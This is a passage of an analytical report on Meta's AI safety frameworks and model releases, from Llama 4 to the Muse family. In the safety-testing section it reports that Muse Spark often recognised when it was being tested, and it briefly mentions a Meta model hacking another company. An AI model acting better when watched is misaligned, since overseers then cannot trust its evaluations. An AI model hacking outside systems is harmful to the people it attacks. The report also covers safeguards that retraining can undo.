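Cox could have cited the Frontier AI Framework, a safety policy that Meta published on 3 February 2025, a month before the interview. It set out what the company would do if a model came close to enabling a catastrophe. Meta would "stop development" of a model at the critical level if it could not reduce the risk.

Meta replaced this policy on 7 April 2026 with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of human control over AI.

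| Risk level | Test in April 2026 | Measure in February 2025 | Measure in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
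| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to one | Release | Deploy |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version more rigorous. The new test is stricter because a model need only be a material factor in a catastrophe ("substantially contribute"), rather than the essential factor ("uniquely enable"). The measures have loosened less in practice than their labels suggest. The earlier promise to stop already had an exception for risks that Meta could reduce, and Meta still cannot continue developing a critical model unless the catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

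The framework has two baselines for judging added risk. It covers only outcomes that people could not bring about using existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". By that standard, Meta cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a similar one from a competitor. But the framework also describes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. The comparison group in these studies may use existing AI models, so a new model can look safe because an older one already gives the same help.

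For open-weight releases, Meta's evaluators assume that attackers can retrain the model, so they train it on relevant tasks themselves to estimate the most it could do. The cybersecurity tests begin with simple hacking exercises, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. This threshold is fairly low, because a model with an independent 13% chance of success on each attempt would reach it (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Meta provisionally treats a model that reaches the threshold as high risk and will not deploy it until harder and more realistic tests are complete.

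The example standard for biological weapons requires a model above the moderate level to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting round its safeguards. Meta says it may require higher rates where the risk is greater.

Refusals are a weak defence for a model that anyone can retrain. Several of the framework's cybersecurity safeguards, including rate limits, identity checks and monitoring for abuse, work only on a server the user doesn't control, so a person running a private copy can leave them out. To release the weights of a high-risk model under its own rules, Meta would need protection that survives retraining. Filtering the training data might offer this, at least for biology.

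Meta also applies these rules to itself, since its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk approves each deployment. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable within Meta AI, where the company kept control of the weights. That judgment does not cover an open release, and the framework requires an updated report when a closed model becomes open.

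Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. By then it had renamed its policy the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and it may also have changed the thresholds. Meta said the model met the thresholds for release and had received extra safety training. It published detailed results with the weights, but not yet the full evaluation report.

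## What Meta did with its models after the interview

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, a month after Cox had described Llama 4 to investors. It also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model still in training. The table compares the release with what Cox had said in *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference*.

| What Cox promised | What Meta released in April 2025 |
|---|---|
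| The ability of the large Llama 3 models in "really small models" that could run on one machine or on a device | Two models that each ran on one server, but not on a phone |
| Reasoning | No reasoning model |
| Use of a web browser and other tools | Models that could call tools a developer had connected, with no browsing agent |
| Direct handling of speech and images | Models that took in text and images and produced text, with no speech |

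Meta came closest to keeping the first promise. Scout and Maverick are both mixtures of experts, which means each model is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Cox had told the investors that developers were still working out how to use this design well. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion per token. The largest Llama 3 model uses all 405 billion of its parameters, so Maverick needs about one twenty-fourth of the computation per token. In Meta's own tests, Scout scored 57.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.0% for the largest Llama 3 model.

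The memory savings were smaller, because a computer has to hold all of a model's parameters even if it uses few of them at once. Maverick takes up almost as much memory as the largest Llama 3 model. Scout fits on one H100 if its weights are compressed to four bits each, which brings them to about 55 gigabytes. The models were cheap to run on a server but too big for most personal devices.

The lack of reasoning was a more serious failure, since Cox had called reasoning "the basis of what's expected in a new model today". Kahn (2026) recalls in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that critics widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud.

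The best-known complaint concerned LMArena, a public ranking in which people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked near the top, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Meta's announcement called the entry experimental, but LMArena's operators said the company should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. According to Kahn, Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores.

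### Who took over from Cox

Cox still ran the generative AI teams seven weeks after the release. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reports that he split the teams into two groups in a memo to staff on 27 May 2025. Connor Hayes would run AI products, including the Meta AI assistant. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would run AGI Foundations, the group responsible for Llama and for improving its reasoning and voice abilities. FAIR stayed separate, except for one team. Meta hoped that smaller groups would develop products faster. It cut no jobs in the reorganization.

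This arrangement lasted a few weeks. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In December CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Cox no longer oversaw the generative AI unit and that Meta had made the change after Llama 4's poor release.

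At the start of December 2026, Meta's online biography of Cox still listed him as leading the Generative AI and AI Research organisations, as well as the main apps. This conflicts with CNBC's account, which is more likely to be right because the biography is undated and describes a structure from before the May 2025 memo. Kahn also names Wang as the leader of the laboratory that made Meta's next models.

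Cox is therefore still chief product officer and in charge of the main apps, but he almost certainly no longer runs Meta's model development. He has probably lost direct control of the assistant too, since CNBC reports that former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman heads the lab's product and applied research arm.

### The closed release

In July 2025, Zuckerberg prepared the public for a change of policy by writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of the risks of powerful models. That month, CNBC reported that leaders of the new laboratory favoured a closed model. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was unchanged.

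Unnamed insiders gave CNBC other motives in December. They said that Llama 4's failure had done much to change Zuckerberg's mind, and that some people at Meta were upset that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's architecture in its R1 model. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025), also citing unnamed people, reported that Meta's next model might be closed so that the company could sell access to it.

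The complaint about DeepSeek is a weak reason to withhold weights. Meta had described its models' architecture, or design, in published papers, so a competitor could copy it without downloading the weights. The commercial motive is more plausible because it fits Meta's later actions.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. At first the model ran only in Meta's own products, apart from a private preview for chosen partners, which made it even less accessible than competitors' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

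Muse Spark was a much better model than Llama 4. It was Meta's first reasoning model, which meant it could work through a problem in steps and try another approach when the first failed. Meta said it had matched Maverick's ability with less than a tenth of the computation. Muse Spark scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, while the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at the time scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that many developers still saw the closed release as a loss, because Meta had made open weights mainstream.

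Meta began selling wider access on 9 July with Muse Spark 1.1. It was the first Spark model with an API, which lets other companies' software use a model on Meta's servers (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). On 5 August, Meta released version 1.2, which was better at programming, and Muse Code, a programming agent.

### The return to open weights

Five days later, on 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark and designed it to run on a laptop. Compressed to four bits per weight, the model takes up about 15 gigabytes, so it is much closer than Scout to the small models Cox had described.

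Glimmer's licence, the standard open-source licence Apache 2.0, is also less restrictive than Llama's. It lets anyone use, change and sell the model, whatever their size or purpose. But Meta did not publish everything that went into making the model, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* points out, so Glimmer still does not meet the stricter definitions of open source.

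Zuckerberg published his essay *The Future is for Everyone* on the same day. In it, he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He wrote that open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting close to the best American ones, and he opposed restricting access to them. He wanted the US government to remove obstacles for American developers, including disadvantages in obtaining training data, so that their open models could become the best in the world.

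Nolan suggests other motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness gave the company a way to stand out and a political argument for government support. This is a journalist's interpretation rather than an insider's report, but it is plausible because a company whose best model trails its competitors' gives up less by publishing weights, and Zuckerberg's proposals would help Meta directly.

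According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), the essay also promised an independent board that would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

Meta also said in August that it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that Meta had made no such promise for version 1.3.

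| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| By 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open, Muse Model License |

Muse Wonder is the strongest of these models. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company offers it only through the API and Muse Code, and a version called Muse Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta built both on larger base models than Muse Spark's. Kitson reports that Wang gave performance as well as security as a reason for keeping such models closed, but does not explain what Wang meant by performance. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful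 models secret.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta published it about ten weeks after the closed original and nineteen months after the interview. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token. It provided most of what Cox had promised for Llama 4. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes a reasoning model that can browse the web, operate a computer, and take in sound and images directly. The post does not mention spoken answers, which Cox had also wanted.

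The model is large, though Meta advertises it as one that people can run at home. Running it takes two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 816 of the 1,024 gigabytes. The computers must read about 42 gigabytes for each token, and their memory supplies 1.2 terabytes a second, so they could produce at most about 29 tokens a second if they worked in turn. That is fast enough for one person, but few people own this equipment.

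#### The licence

Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers can adapt the model and build it into their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in a 12-month period. Products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence bars military and critical-infrastructure uses.

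Llama's licence had also required a separate deal, but only for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which were a handful of Meta's biggest competitors. The new limit could affect many cloud companies, and it applies to the business that competes most directly with Meta's API. An organisation that runs the model for itself keeps the independence Zuckerberg wrote about, but a large host's customers depend on the host's agreement with Meta.

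Kitson presents the release as a way to benefit from the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements. Glimmer is a better candidate for this exemption than Muse Spark Open. The exemption is for truly open-source models, and Muse Spark Open's licence restricts who may sell it and what people may do with it. The exemption also excludes models that pose a systemic risk, which a model of Muse Spark Open's size is more likely to do.

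#### Safety testing

Meta intended the extra training to make the model harder to misuse when run without the hosted version's filters, and it reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. In its announcement, Meta did not mention any review by the independent board that Zuckerberg had promised.

Retraining can still undo these safeguards, and the software for it is easy to get. PyTorch's post recommends TorchTitan, a free tool for retraining large models, which supported Muse Spark Open from the day of release.

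The test results are also harder to interpret because Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had earlier found that the original Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Kahn reports that Meta found initial evidence of this effect on a small subset of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, but did not consider it a reason to delay the release. Researchers with the weights of Muse Spark Open can now study whether it does the same.

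#### Scores against other open models

Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, and the company's own results support this. The model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents, compared with 31.1 for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The comparison with Chinese models is closer. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, behind GLM 5.3, Qwen3.8 and the leader, Kimi K3, which scored 85. On MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which of 220 software tools a task requires and use them in the right order, it scored 89.2 and beat every other model in Meta's comparison, including the Chinese ones. On these scores, Zuckerberg's aim of making American open models the best in the world was within reach for tool use but not yet for programming, one of the two jobs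 Meta had built the model for. After Llama 4, results from outside testers would be more convincing than Meta's own table.

### What happened to Cox's reasons for openness

Meta's change of policy most weakens Cox's argument about hiring. When the company urgently needed researchers in 2025, it offered pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of the people it hired preferred closed models. Axios reported in May 2025 that important staff were leaving, some for the French company Mistral, even though Meta still published all its main language models. Openness may still attract researchers who never receive such large offers, but there is no sign that the return to open weights has improved recruitment.

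His argument about outside improvements has regained more of its force. Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the closed Muse Spark 1.3, so a method that makes one run faster should usually work on the other. The benefit may be smaller for Muse Wonder, which has a different base model.

Cox had also said that learning from wide use was a benefit of openness, but Meta now gets this more directly from a closed model. Vercel, which hosts web software, offers a much cheaper version of Muse Spark 1.2, called Contributor, and in exchange Meta may train its models on customers' inputs and outputs.

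The reopening restored part of the safety argument, because outsiders can again inspect a powerful recent model, though not Muse Wonder. Releasing the closed version first also gave Meta ten weeks to watch how people misused Muse Spark 1.2 on its own servers before it published the weights, an advantage that Llama's releases lacked.

Zuckerberg and Wang later explained the geopolitics that Cox had only mentioned. Wang expects open-source AI to dominate and wants its centre to remain in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considers that a good result, according to Kitson. A year earlier, insiders had described nearly the opposite view, that DeepSeek's use of Llama's design was a reason to stop publishing.

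The business case for releasing models openly has also changed. Meta gave up little revenue by doing so when it had no models to sell, but a company that runs Muse Spark Open on its own servers might otherwise have paid for version 1.2 through Meta's API.
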